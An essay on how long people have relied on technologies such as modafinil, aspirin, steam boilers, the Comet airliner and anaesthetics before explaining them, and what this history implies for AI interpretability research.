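# Has understanding kept pace with technology? The historical record and what it implies for AI interpretability

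## What would it mean for understanding to keep pace with a technology?

People often use a technology widely before anyone can explain how it works. Doctors recommended aspirin for most of a century without knowing what it did inside the body, and ironmakers made good iron before there was a science of metals. The explanation usually came later, occasionally much later, and until then people had to decide how far to trust a technology they couldn't explain.

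AI models are a recent case. Developers train a model on large amounts of data instead of writing out the rules it follows, and the result is a vast set of numbers that don't directly show why the model behaves as it does. Interpretability research tries to explain that behaviour from the model's internal workings. Whether it can mature in time is an open question, and one way to approach it is to ask how long it took people to explain earlier technologies.

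Understanding, in the explanatory sense that is useful here, means knowing why a system behaves as it does, well enough to predict what it would do under different conditions. This usually requires knowing the mechanism, that is, the parts and interactions that produce the behaviour. People can know a great deal about a technology without understanding it in this sense, as the leaflet in a box of pills shows.

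### Three kinds of knowledge on one drug label

Modafinil (brand name Provigil) is a drug that keeps people awake. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approved it in 1998, and doctors prescribe it to adults whose sleepiness comes with narcolepsy, sleep apnea or shift work. Much of the label, Cephalon's *PROVIGIL (modafinil) tablets, for oral use, C-IV* (2022), concerns whether the drug works and how to use it. Patients tolerate 400 mg a day well, but there is no consistent evidence that this helps them more than 200 mg. The label recommends 200 mg a day, taken in the morning or, for shift workers, about an hour before work, and half that for people with severe liver disease.

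A doctor can know all of this without knowing why the drug works. Teva states in its copy of the label that the "mechanism(s) through which modafinil promotes wakefulness is unknown."

A drug label can call a mechanism "unknown" when researchers have evidence about it that they have not yet fitted together, as the rest of the modafinil passage shows. Modafinil binds to the dopamine transporter, a protein that clears the chemical messenger dopamine from the gaps between nerve cells, and it did not keep mice awake if they lacked that protein. So the transporter seems to matter. But a drug that blocks dopamine receptors cancels the waking effect of amphetamine in rats and does not cancel modafinil's, so how modafinil's action on the transporter causes wakefulness remains unclear. The label text that the FDA approved in 2004 had the wording "precise mechanism(s)"; the later version omits "precise."

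The same label does explain a different effect. Modafinil stimulates enzymes that break down other drugs, so it can make contraceptive pills less effective during treatment and for a month afterwards. Because Teva knows which enzymes are involved, it can extend the warning to other medicines they clear, including the immune suppressant cyclosporine and two sedatives. With this explanatory understanding, Teva can predict interactions between drugs that a patient has not yet combined. But such understanding is limited to particular behaviours, so somebody may be able to explain one thing a product does and not another, even the thing people buy it for.

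None of this kept modafinil off the market. According to *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*, a review of methods for working out how drugs act, the FDA does not require a known mechanism if a drug is shown to be safe and somewhat effective.

### Intellectual debt

*Intellectual Debt*, by the law and technology scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2022), also begins with the modafinil sentence. Intellectual debt is his term for relying on answers that work but have no explanation yet. It builds up through trial and error. A company tests substances on mice, takes the promising ones into human trials and wins approval if patients improve, and nobody needs a theory at any step. Researchers may supply one later, or never. Zittrain does not think relying on such answers is foolish, and says that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked.

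Zittrain worries about accumulation, partly because the number of possible combinations grows so quickly. If nobody knows how two drugs act, the way to find out whether they are safe together is to try them together. Twenty such drugs make 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations of two or more. Zittrain writes that the number of tests must grow exponentially, which is right if any combination might matter. If only pairs matter, it grows more slowly, though still much faster than the number of drugs. Either way, nobody runs all the tests, and some bad combinations come to light only once patients take them. Knowing the mechanism makes much of this testing unnecessary, as one fact about modafinil and a family of enzymes does for a whole list of medicines.

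One system's answers can also become another's inputs. Zittrain describes how, in 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen found a used book on fly genetics on sale at Amazon for just over $1.7 million. Every day one seller set its price at 99.83% of a rival's, and the rival set its own at 127.059% of the first seller's. Each round therefore multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.27059, or about 1.27, and at that rate a $50 book passes $1.7 million in 44 rounds. Each rule was simple and made sense for the seller using it, but neither seller had worked out what the two would do together. If rules this simple can interact so badly, he argues, thousands of interacting machine-learning systems will be far harder to predict, especially when one system's output becomes another's data.

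Programmers have an older term, technical debt, for the extra work that hasty changes to a system create later. Zittrain's example is a routine update that went wrong at the Royal Bank of Scotland in 2012 and left millions of people unable to get at their money or pay anyone. The trouble lasted for days while the bank worked out the cause. The debt was clearly the bank's, and because people had written the code, a bank with enough money could hire someone to decipher or replace it.

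Intellectual debt differs on both counts. No one ever had the explanation, so it can't be recovered by asking a retired programmer. The debt can also build up where systems with different owners interact and nobody is responsible for the whole, as happened with the two booksellers. Eliminating it takes research, which may fail.

### Mokyr's epistemic base

The economic historian Joel Mokyr drew a similar distinction while studying a different question, why bursts of invention before the Industrial Revolution kept petering out. He received half of the 2025 economics prize in memory of Alfred Nobel, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences defines his terms in *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025). Propositional knowledge is a systematic description of regularities in nature that shows why something works. Prescriptive knowledge is the instructions, drawings or recipes for making it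 work.

Prescriptive knowledge is the "how to use it" part of the modafinil label. The rest is propositional knowledge, because Mokyr (1999), in *Knowledge, Technology, and Economic Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, counts even the fact that a technique works as the smallest possible piece of propositional knowledge. The propositional knowledge that underlies a technique is its epistemic base. The base can be wide or narrow, and the narrowest contains only the fact that the technique works.

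Mokyr claims that a technique soon stops improving when little is known about why it works. He explains this most clearly in *The European Enlightenment, the Industrial Revolution, and Modern Economic Growth* (2007). Someone who knows why a device works can more easily debug it and adapt it to new circumstances. Above all, that person knows what will not work, and so wastes less effort on experiments that are bound to fail. A person without such knowledge can still make progress by trial and error, but slowly and at greater cost.

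Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccination of 1796 shows both halves of the claim. It was one of the most successful techniques in history, but it led to no other vaccine until the germ theory of disease prevailed decades later. Its users also could not reliably fix it when it failed. Mokyr reports that flare-ups of smallpox from ignorance and improper use were common until the end of the nineteenth century.

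Mokyr's larger thesis, that the two kinds of knowledge began to feed each other in the eighteenth century and so made economic growth self-sustaining, is more contentious. Historians of science tend to credit the steam engine and other key inventions to tinkering, according to *Joel Mokyr’s economy of ideas*, an Engelsberg Ideas essay whose writer sides with Mokyr. No one had tested the thesis directly before Koschnick (2025), in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, set out to estimate the effect of such spillovers on innovation in England between 1600 and 1800. The narrower claim about extending and repairing techniques could hold even if the larger thesis is wrong. If tinkerers did build the steam engine without theory, it is another example of a technology that worked on a narrow base of knowledge.

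### Explanation lag, incident lag and coverage

Explanation lag is the time from a technology's first wide use to a broadly accepted explanation of how it works. Aspirin shows why measuring this lag takes more than subtracting one date from another.

Aspirin went on sale in 1899. According to the Nobel Prize organisation's page on the pharmacologist *John R. Vane*, Vane showed in 1971, 72 years later, that the drug works by inhibiting the formation of hormone-like substances called prostaglandins. But the University of Chicago Chronicle's *How aspirin works* (1995) announced that the drug's workings had "remained a mystery until now", because a team at the university had found how aspirin disables the enzyme that makes prostaglandins. Counting to that discovery makes the lag 96 years. Zittrain also uses 1995, citing the Chronicle article, but he counts from aspirin's discovery in 1897 and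 gets roughly a century.

The scientists' claim was smaller than the headline's. Loll, Picot and Garavito (1995), in *The structural basis of aspirin activity inferred from the crystal structure*, state as background where aspirin alters the enzyme, then use a crystal structure to show how the alteration blocks the channel leading to the enzyme's core. The usual vocabulary of pharmacology doesn't favour the later date either. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* defines a "mode of action" as a change in how cells function or look, and a "mechanism of action" as the specific targets or pathways that a drug affects. The 1971 account identifies a pathway, so it already qualifies as a mechanism.

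Which date to use depends on what the explanation is for. The earlier account is enough to identify the process aspirin interrupts. The later one mattered to chemists who wanted a painkiller that spares the stomach, because the enzyme comes in two forms and they needed to know how the forms differ. An estimate of the lag can be wrong by decades if it doesn't specify the level of explanation.

An average lag calculated only from technologies that have been explained is too short, because it leaves out those still unexplained. Modafinil, for example, went on the US market in February 1999 and was still unexplained more than 21 years later, according to the June 2020 copy of its label that Zittrain cites.

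Incident lag is the time from a failure to a broadly accepted account of its cause. It can be short even where the explanation lag is long, because finding out what broke is often easier than finding out how the whole system works. A short incident lag is therefore only limited evidence that engineers understand the system. They may trace an outage to a patch and still be unable to predict what the next patch will do. The measure also leaves out failures that nobody notices.

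Coverage is the share of what is deployed that someone can explain at a given moment. It includes the cases still unexplained, which an average lag leaves out, but it depends heavily on who does the counting. Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*, started from published estimates that 7% of approved drugs had no known primary target (the molecule in the body through which a drug has its main effect) and that up to 18% had no well-defined mechanism. They took 1,382 approved drugs from a standard database and found 127 without a target. Setting aside those to which the question didn't apply, such as diagnostic agents, left 78. For most of these, other scientists had already published a plausible target that the database's curators had missed. A literature search and a database update reduced the number to 13, about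 1% of the total, so coverage rose mainly because someone checked the existing literature.

The count can also overstate how many drugs are explained. Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues found that specialists agreed on the targets of benzquinamide, an anti-nausea drug, although nobody had published direct evidence for them. When the team tested the drug, it had almost no effect on those targets. Until then, any tally would have listed benzquinamide as explained. The result also depends on which drugs are counted. Of the 361 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2000 and 2015, 61 (17%) had no known target, according to *Network Analysis of Drug–target Interactions*. Coverage also assesses each thing separately, so the two booksellers' pricing rules would score 100%.

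### Whose understanding?

Coverage requires only that someone can explain the technology, and that person may be far removed from whoever has to act on the explanation. Mokyr defines a society's useful knowledge as all the knowledge in its members' minds and storage devices, and most people get by on a small part of it. A plumber can fix a leak without studying hydraulics. The important factors are how many people hold a piece of knowledge and how hard it is for everyone else to get it from them. Owners who regard their knowledge as a source of wealth or power guard it, which makes it harder to get.

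This matters for supervision, which means checking a technology in use with the power to correct, restrict or withdraw it. A supervisor such as a drug regulator is outside the firm and may know much less than the firm does about its product. It may also know things the firm does not, since it sees the products of many firms and can notice what happens when a patient takes two of them. But much of what it learns after approval is about outcomes, and that information is patchy. Teva warns that the reports of side effects on the Provigil label are voluntary and come from a population of uncertain size, so nobody can reliably estimate how common the effects are.

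If a product's maker understands it and the supervisor does not, disclosure can close the gap, which is why Zittrain wants academics to be able to scrutinise AI systems. Disclosure helps far less when the maker does not understand the product either. His example is Inception, an image classifier from Google. Its builders knew how they had built it but could not explain how it got any given picture right. Students at MIT changed the pixels of a cat photograph in ways no human would notice, and the classifier labelled it as guacamole with complete confidence. An inspector with all of Google's code would have been no better able than Google to predict that error.

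## Did older technologies work before anyone could explain them?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called the kind of ignorance that Inception's builders faced "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology." He points out that if a food delivery app lets customers tip the driver, a person wrote that feature, but nobody can say precisely why an AI model summarising a financial document chose one word over another.

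Many machines worked for decades before anyone could explain them, so understanding has not always kept pace with technology. Machine-learning researchers were already arguing about these precedents in 2017.

### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, Google researcher Ali Rahimi accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for a paper he had written with Ben Recht ten years earlier. In his speech, he said that machine learning had become alchemy, complaining that the field relied more and more on tricks that worked well but that nobody understood. Synced (2017) reported the remark and an angry response from Yann LeCun of Facebook.

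In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Rahimi and Recht (2017) explained that they had used "alchemy" to describe a way of working that produces practical results, not as an insult. One example was batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network during training. They admired it but did not understand it. They also reported that changing only the order in which a computer adds numbers could lead training to a drastically different solution. Because researchers adjust their models until a familiar training algorithm can fit them, a better algorithm can make the same models perform worse on new data.

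They wanted researchers to run simple controlled experiments, as a physicist would, and to use "because it worked" as a justification only as a last resort. They did not ask anyone to slow down or wait for theorems.

In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called Rahimi's charge insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that engineering artefacts have almost always come before the theory that explains them. The telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, radio before information theory and the computer before computer science. He said this happens because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up complex ones only once they have practical importance.

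LeCun also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, even though the networks worked, because nobody could guarantee that training would converge on an answer. They turned instead to methods they could prove things about. LeCun said that attacking a field because its theory lagged behind its practice was "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz."

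Part of LeCun's reply misses Rahimi and Recht's point, since they were not asking anyone to give up a method that worked. LeCun also agreed that the field needed better understanding. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a 2018 post on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, added a precedent that suits both sides by describing cryptography as a kind of alchemy before Claude Shannon, and later Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, gave it a theory. The two sides disagree about how much it matters that people go without an explanation in the meantime. People used the steam engine, LeCun's own example, for more than a century without one, and it killed many of them.

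### Steam power before and after Carnot

Thomas Newcomen's engine of about 1712 pumped water out of mines even though people at the time apparently misunderstood how it worked. Steam filled a cylinder, a spray of cold water condensed it, and the pressure of the air outside pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. According to a lecture by the Kyoto engineer Hideo Yoshida, people credited the vacuum with moving the piston and overlooked the atmosphere. Evangelista Torricelli had already demonstrated air pressure with his barometer in the 1640s.

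John Smeaton, an engineer who measured engines carefully, tried to make Newcomen's more efficient, but according to Yoshida the first essential improvement was James Watt's, half a century after the first engine. Watt saw that the cold spray also chilled the cylinder, so the next charge of steam had to reheat it. He condensed the steam in a separate vessel and kept the cylinder hot, an idea he patented in 1769. This took measurement and some knowledge of heat, but not thermodynamics, which did not yet exist.

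High-pressure steam engines, the next large step, also worked before anyone could explain why they saved fuel. From the early nineteenth century, Richard Trevithick and others ran engines at more than 30 pounds per square inch, while earlier boilers had rarely exceeded 10. Builders knew from the coal bills that the new engines used less fuel. In Cornwall, Joel Lean began inspecting the engines at copper mines, mainly to improve their efficiency, and engineers there could copy the designs that performed well.

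In 1824 the French military engineer Sadi Carnot complained in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Heat* that people hardly understood the theory of steam engines and were still improving the engines almost by chance. He wanted to know whether the work that heat can do had an upper limit, and whether some substance could do better than steam (APS News, *June 12, 1824*, 2009).

Carnot imagined an ideal engine that could also run backwards, using work to carry heat from a cold place to a hot one. Suppose some other engine got more work out of the same heat. Then it could drive the ideal engine in reverse, return all the heat to where it came from and have work left over, for nothing. Since that is impossible, no engine can beat the ideal one, whatever substance it uses. In modern terms the largest fraction of heat that an engine can turn into work is

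1 − T(cold) / T(hot),

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine with steam at 100°C and a condenser at 30°C can therefore convert at most 1 − 303/373, or about 19%. Raising the steam to 150°C, which takes a pressure of nearly five atmospheres, lifts the limit to 28%. Trevithick's customers had been enjoying the benefit for two decades before anyone could give this reason for it.

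Carnot's reasoning had a flaw, because he treated heat as a fluid that passes through the engine undiminished. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, corrected it around 1850 by recognising that some of the heat turns into work, which led to the first and second laws of thermodynamics. The explanation lag is nearly 140 years counting from Newcomen, or about 80 from Watt's patent. Few people noticed Carnot's work before Clausius and Thomson took it up. According to MacTutor's *Carnot, Sadi*, it was almost completely ignored for the eight years until his death, and APS News adds that it did not immediately make engines more efficient.

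The theory was more useful for ruling things out, as Mokyr would expect when a technique gains a wider epistemic base. In 1853 the inventor John Ericsson tested a ship driven by hot-air engines, which he expected to use the same heat over and over. The theory rules this out, however well the engines are built. Theory also led directly to some new machines. Carl von Linde designed his refrigerators of the 1870s from thermodynamics, and Rudolf Diesel began in the 1890s by trying to build an engine that came close to Carnot's ideal. He had to give up much of his first design, but it is hard to imagine anyone arriving at his engine by adjusting Watt's.

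So LeCun is right about steam. The engine came first, and so did most of the improvements that made it pay.

### What made boilers safer?

High-pressure steam engines burned less coal, but the pressure could burst their boilers. Explosions began on American rivers in 1816, less than a decade after Robert Fulton's first commercial steamboat, and engineers disagreed about the cause for decades. Some thought water decomposed inside the boiler and the hydrogen exploded. Others thought water flashed into steam all at once when it struck overheated metal.

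In 1830, after a boiler explosion on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis, the US Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers exploded. Historians often call this the first federal research grant. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes how the institute's investigators built a small glass boiler to see the water level, and burst larger boilers in a quarry. When they injected water into a hot boiler, the pressure fell, and it fell further as they added more. They found that a slow rise in pressure could burst a boiler as violently as a sudden one. They also found no hydrogen. These simple controlled experiments, of the kind Rahimi and Recht would ask for in machine learning, ruled out several wrong theories twenty years before there was a correct theory of heat.

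The findings took much longer to reach people on the river. The institute reported in 1836 and 1837, but only 500 copies of the explosions report were printed, apart from a serial version in its journal. Congress passed a law in 1838, after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed at least 150 people. The law called for inspections twice a year but didn't say what inspectors should look for, and their only income was a $5 fee from the boat's owner.

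A second law, passed in 1852, was stricter. Inspectors now had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler tested this way leaks or splits instead of exploding. Congress also required safety valves, one of them in a locked case to prevent tampering, and gave inspectors the power to license engineers.

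Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimated how far passengers and crew travelled on the western rivers each year and divided the number of boiler explosions by that distance. The rate fell from about 0.08 explosions per million person-miles in 1825 to 0.008 in 1852, a tenfold improvement before the stronger law took effect. But travel grew about fortyfold over the same years, so by their figures the number of explosions rose from roughly 4 a year to 16. This helps to explain why the public saw a growing scandal while each journey was becoming safer.

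Langlois and colleagues detected no effect from the 1838 law, but the explosion rate dropped sharply after the 1852 law. In 1853 there were about 0.0022 explosions per million person-miles, compared with the 0.0095 expected from the earlier trend. By 1860 the gap had narrowed, to 0.0022 against 0.0037, because the expected rate kept falling and the actual rate did not. To check the timing, they tested other start dates for the effect, and found no effect with dates before 1852 and a weaker one with later dates. They attribute the drop to the law, especially its pressure tests.

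The earlier decline in steamboat boiler explosions probably owed more to practical improvements in equipment than to theory or law. Boats' water pumps used to run off the main drive shaft, so they stopped whenever the boat stopped, while the fires kept burning. That is why most explosions happened at or near docks. In the years before 1852, owners widely adopted the "doctor pump", which kept feeding the boiler while the boat was stopped. Boilermakers also replaced cast iron with wrought iron in the boiler heads. Rivermen had noticed that explosions tended to happen when the water in the boiler was low, and that was enough to act on even though their explanations were wrong.

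Leveson (2004) argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that safety devices failed because engineers did not understand what happened inside a boiler, and that accident rates fell rapidly only once they did, well after the middle of the century. The river figures don't fit this account, since the accident rate had already fallen far by then. But some safety devices did disappoint, including one with scientific backing. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, treats the Evans safety guard, which the Treasury introduced on steamboats under the 1852 law, as a failure of "scientific technology."

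The timing in Britain fits Leveson's account better. *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (Bartrip, 1980) reports that recorded deaths from boilers on land rose from 209 in the 1840s to 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s. Some of the rise reflects better records and more boilers. From about 1870 deaths fell, even though boiler use kept growing. Legislation cannot explain this decline, because Parliament did not pass the *Boiler Explosions Act* until 1882, and the Act provided only for inquiries after an explosion.

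Those inquiries met a need, since incident lag can be long simply for lack of competent investigators. Until then, the usual investigation was a coroner's inquest, where a jury with no engineering knowledge almost always returned a verdict of accidental death. The engineer William Fairbairn complained that owners took this as permission to carry on as before.

Fairbairn founded a private inspection association in Manchester in 1855, partly to keep the government out. Inspected boilers had a good record, but the owners who paid for inspection were probably more careful to begin with, and in 1870 fewer than 20,000 of Britain's 100,000 to 200,000 boilers were independently inspected. Bartrip finds the fall in deaths hard to explain. He suspects the main cause was better construction, as mild steel replaced wrought iron from 1865 and machine riveting became normal in the 1870s. He accepts that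 private inspection, better medical care and an 1880 law making employers liable for injuries may also have contributed.

Thermodynamics was half a century old when a boiler destroyed the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in March 1905 and killed 58 people. The state adopted a short set of boiler rules, which limited cast-iron systems to 25 pounds per square inch, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). ASME published its first national boiler code in 1915. The code grew from 114 small pages to more than 16,000 by 2001, covering materials, welding and inspection. Forty-nine states have written parts of it into law. ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to the code outstanding, but ASME publishes the code, and its history does not compare that record with the record of equipment built without the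 code.

Compulsory pressure tests and practical improvements in construction have the best evidence of improving safety. The general theory of heat seems to have done little for safety, but narrower knowledge helped, such as how iron weakens when water no longer covers it.

### The Comet

Aircraft designers in the 1950s had far more theory than the boilermakers. The Wright brothers had flown in 1903 using their own wind-tunnel measurements, and by 1918 Ludwig Prandtl had developed a theory of how a wing of finite length produces lift. Engineers had also known since the nineteenth century about fatigue, in which metal can crack under repeated loads much too small to break it at once.

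The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. It flew high, so its cabin had to be pressurised on every flight, and the metal skin stretched slightly each time. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded the fleet while engineers modified everything they thought might have caused the crash. They had not found the cause when flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, with 21 people on board.

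Investigators at Farnborough then put a whole Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to imitate flights. The cabin split in June, after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. A fatigue crack had started at the corner of an opening in the skin, where the stress was much higher than the designers had calculated. Wreckage from Elba showed the same kind of failure.

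De Havilland had tested for fatigue. A section of cabin had survived some 18,000 cycles of pressure, which seemed ample. But the company had earlier loaded the same section to twice its working pressure to prove its strength. This permanently stretched the most heavily stressed metal and left it compressed when the load came off, and compressed metal resists cracking. The test section therefore resisted fatigue better than any aircraft in service. The test result was misleading because the people running the test did not understand this mechanism, and the boiler inspectors' simple pressure test could have the same weakness. Once investigators knew what to look for, though, the incident lag was about five months, compared with decades for boilers.

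### When science came first

Radio is a doubtful example on LeCun's list because the theory of electromagnetic waves came decades before anyone sold a radio. James Clerk Maxwell worked out in 1865 that the waves should travel through space, Heinrich Hertz produced them in the late 1880s to test the theory, and Guglielmo Marconi used them to build a telegraph in the 1890s. LeCun includes radio because it came before information theory, which Shannon published in 1948, but that theory only added an account of how much information the waves could carry. The computer is a doubtful example too, since Alan Turing described a universal computing machine on paper in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one.

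Even parts of radio worked before physicists could explain them. When Marconi reported a signal across the Atlantic in 1901, physicists expected radio waves to travel straight and miss the other side. Arthur Kennelly and Oliver Heaviside proposed a reflecting layer in the upper atmosphere the next year, and Edward Appleton confirmed it in the 1920s. Meanwhile, listeners used crystal detectors, which pass current in one direction, though no one could satisfactorily explain why until the late 1930s.

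The transistor came out of the quantum theory of solids. At Bell Labs, William Shockley's first idea for an amplifier failed, and John Bardeen attributed the failure to electrons trapped at the semiconductor's surface. While studying that surface, Bardeen and Walter Brattain made a working transistor in December 1947. At first, physicists were not sure how current flowed through it. Within weeks, Shockley worked out the theory of a different kind, the junction transistor, and his colleagues built one about two years later.

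Nuclear power is the clearest case of a technology that was explained before it worked. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium bombarded with neutrons yielded barium, which baffled them. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch realised within weeks that the nucleus had split. Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in December 1942, nearly four years after that explanation, and had to calculate how much uranium and graphite it needed. When a much larger reactor at Hanford lost power soon after it started up in September 1944, physicists had not foreseen the problem, but they knew enough to trace it within days to xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons.

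LeCun's "almost always" is therefore too strong. It fits steam and, less neatly, flight. It does not fit fission at all.

### What "unprecedented" can fairly mean

People relied on Newcomen's engine before they had a theory of it, but Amodei is making a more specific argument about AI. He follows his co-founder Chris Olah in saying that AI models are grown more than they are built. Developers choose the architecture, the data and the training algorithm, much as a gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis, and the mechanisms inside the model then emerge from training. In a footnote, Amodei lists other systems that people understand in principle but not in detail, including economies, snowflakes and the development of the brain, none of which an engineer assembled.

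Newcomen chose the cylinder, piston and spray of his steam engine and could say what each was for, though he had no general theory of heat. AI developers start without even knowing what a trained model's working parts are for, because nobody chose them. When one of Anthropic's models is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, an internal representation of Dallas activates one of Texas, which together with "capital" activates Austin. No programmer wrote these steps, and researchers found them after the model was trained.

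Turing anticipated this in 1950, long before anyone built such a model. He wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant" of what goes on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent (quoted in Bau 2024, *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*).

Drugs are one possible precedent for AI models, because companies select them by results, as training selects a model. Chemists know the full atomic structure of modafinil, but they can't explain how it works in the patient's body, which nobody designed. An AI model differs in that the unexplained part is the product itself.

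Selective breeding is a closer parallel to machine learning, because it too can produce a desired trait before anyone can explain it, along with serious problems nobody selected for. A breeder keeps the animals that perform best without choosing the mechanism behind their performance. Belgian farmers bred cattle for muscle over many generations and produced the enormous Belgian Blue. In 1997 geneticists traced the extra muscle to a fault in the gene for myostatin, a protein that normally limits muscle growth. The cows also often cannot give birth without a caesarean, which the farmers had not selected for.

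So Amodei's claim is fair if he is comparing AI with other machines, but much too strong if he is comparing it with everything people have used. The comparison with breeding also has limits, because breeders start with an animal that already works, while training usually starts with random numbers. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that neural networks ought to be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. People do design the architecture, but not what the model learns. His point about access is stronger. Geneticists had to invent ways of reading DNA before they could find the myostatin fault, whereas a developer can already read every number in a model, change any of them and run the same input again.

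## How long did it take to explain how medicines work?

Medicines are well suited to measuring explanation lags because most have a clear launch date and many published experiments. But a single date for "the explanation" can be misleading, as aspirin's rival dates of 1971 and 1995 showed. An explanation may identify a drug's target, the molecule the drug acts on. It may describe the pathway, the chain of events in the body that the drug changes. Or it may connect the pathway to the illness to explain why the patient improves. Researchers have reached these in different orders for different drugs, and they still argue about all three for some very common drugs.

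### Aspirin

When Bayer launched aspirin, doctors knew it eased pain, lowered fever and reduced swelling, but not why one small molecule had all three effects. Vane came to the question through research on allergies. In 1969 he and Priscilla Piper found that guinea-pig lungs in allergic shock released a substance that made strips of rabbit artery contract, and that aspirin prevented the release.

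In 1971 Vane found that aspirin acts on the pathway by which the body makes prostaglandins. He broke up guinea-pig lung tissue and added arachidonic acid, a fatty acid that the body converts into prostaglandins. He estimated how much prostaglandin the tissue had made from how strongly strips of gut muscle contracted when exposed to the mixture. The more aspirin he added, the less prostaglandin he found. Indomethacin, a more potent drug in patients, had the same effect at a lower concentration.

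Explaining why patients felt better also required evidence that prostaglandins cause the symptoms, and that evidence came at almost the same time. Other researchers found that prostaglandins injected into cats' brains caused fever. In 1972, Sérgio Ferreira infused prostaglandins under volunteers' skin and found that this made other irritating substances hurt more.

Researchers identified aspirin's target last. In 1975 Gerald Roth and Philip Majerus made aspirin with a radioactive label on its acetyl group, the part that distinguishes it from the older drug salicylate. The label stuck to cyclooxygenase, the enzyme that makes prostaglandins. Aspirin had permanently altered the enzyme, and the structural work of 1995 showed how the alteration blocks it.

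This also explained why a low daily dose of aspirin can help prevent heart attacks even though the drug leaves the blood within hours. Nobody at Bayer had been looking for this effect. Platelets, the cell fragments that start blood clots, have no nucleus and so can't make new cyclooxygenase. A small dose of aspirin therefore disables the enzyme for the rest of a platelet's roughly ten-day life.

Some gaps remain. Salicylate blocks the enzyme only weakly in the test tube but reduces inflammation in patients about as well as aspirin does, and pharmacologists don't fully agree on why. Researchers have also had newer effects to explain. Trials had suggested that aspirin reduces the spread of some cancers, and in 2025 Jie Yang, Rahul Roychoudhuri and colleagues at Cambridge proposed an explanation. Platelets release thromboxane, a relative of the prostaglandins, and thromboxane suppresses the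 T cells that would otherwise attack stray tumour cells. Aspirin reduced the spread of cancer in mice, but only if their T cells could respond to thromboxane.

### General anaesthetics

William Morton demonstrated ether in Boston in October 1846, and surgeons in Europe were using it within months. The first serious theory of how it worked came half a century later. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton, working separately, compared how strongly various substances anaesthetised tadpoles with how well they dissolved in olive oil. The better a substance dissolved in oil, the less of it was needed. Cell membranes are fatty, so anaesthetics seemed to work by dissolving in the membranes of nerve cells and disturbing them.

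The correlation is remarkably good. Anaesthetists measure a gas's strength by the concentration at which half of patients do not move when a surgeon cuts the skin. For halothane this is about 0.75% of an atmosphere, and for nitrous oxide about 104%, so halothane is some 140 times stronger. Multiplying each figure by the gas's solubility in oil gives

halothane: 0.0075 × 224 ≈ 1.7

nitrous oxide: 1.04 × 1.4 ≈ 1.5

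which are nearly the same. Someone who knew only the oil solubility of a new gas could make a decent guess at its strength. The lipid theory therefore met part of the test for explanatory understanding, and many researchers accepted it for decades, but it was probably wrong about the mechanism.

Some evidence suggested that anaesthetics did not work simply by dissolving in the fatty membranes of cells. Alcohols dissolve better in fat as their carbon chains get longer, but those with more than about 12 carbon atoms do not anaesthetise tadpoles. Warming a membrane by about one degree disturbs it as much as a surgical dose of anaesthetic does, but a slight fever does not make people unconscious.

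In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb tested anaesthetics on a fat-free preparation of luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow. A wide range of anaesthetics inhibited the enzyme at about the concentrations that anaesthetise animals, so an oily pocket in a protein could account for Meyer and Overton's correlation just as well as a membrane. In 1991 they compared the two mirror-image forms of isoflurane. Both dissolved equally well in fat, as they would in any simple oil, but one acted more strongly on ion channels in snail nerve cells. A protein can easily bind one mirror-image form of a molecule more strongly than the other.

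The best evidence from living animals came in 2003, when Rachel Jurd, Uwe Rudolph and colleagues changed a single amino acid in one part of the GABA-A receptor in mice, a channel that quiets nerve cells when it opens. Normal mice given enough propofol or etomidate, two injected anaesthetics, stop pulling away a pinched paw. The altered mice kept pulling away, and they got back on their feet sooner. The mutation had much less influence on the effects of the gases halothane and enflurane.

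Researchers had a well-supported target for propofol and etomidate 157 years after ether, but only 17 years after propofol went on sale in 1986. Ether and its modern relatives have several candidate targets, with no agreement on how much each contributes. Ketamine, nitrous oxide and xenon seem to work mainly through a different receptor. In 2020 a team at Scripps Research partly revived the idea that anaesthetics act on membranes. The team reported that the drugs break up clusters of fats in the membrane, which releases an enzyme that opens a channel and quiets the cell.

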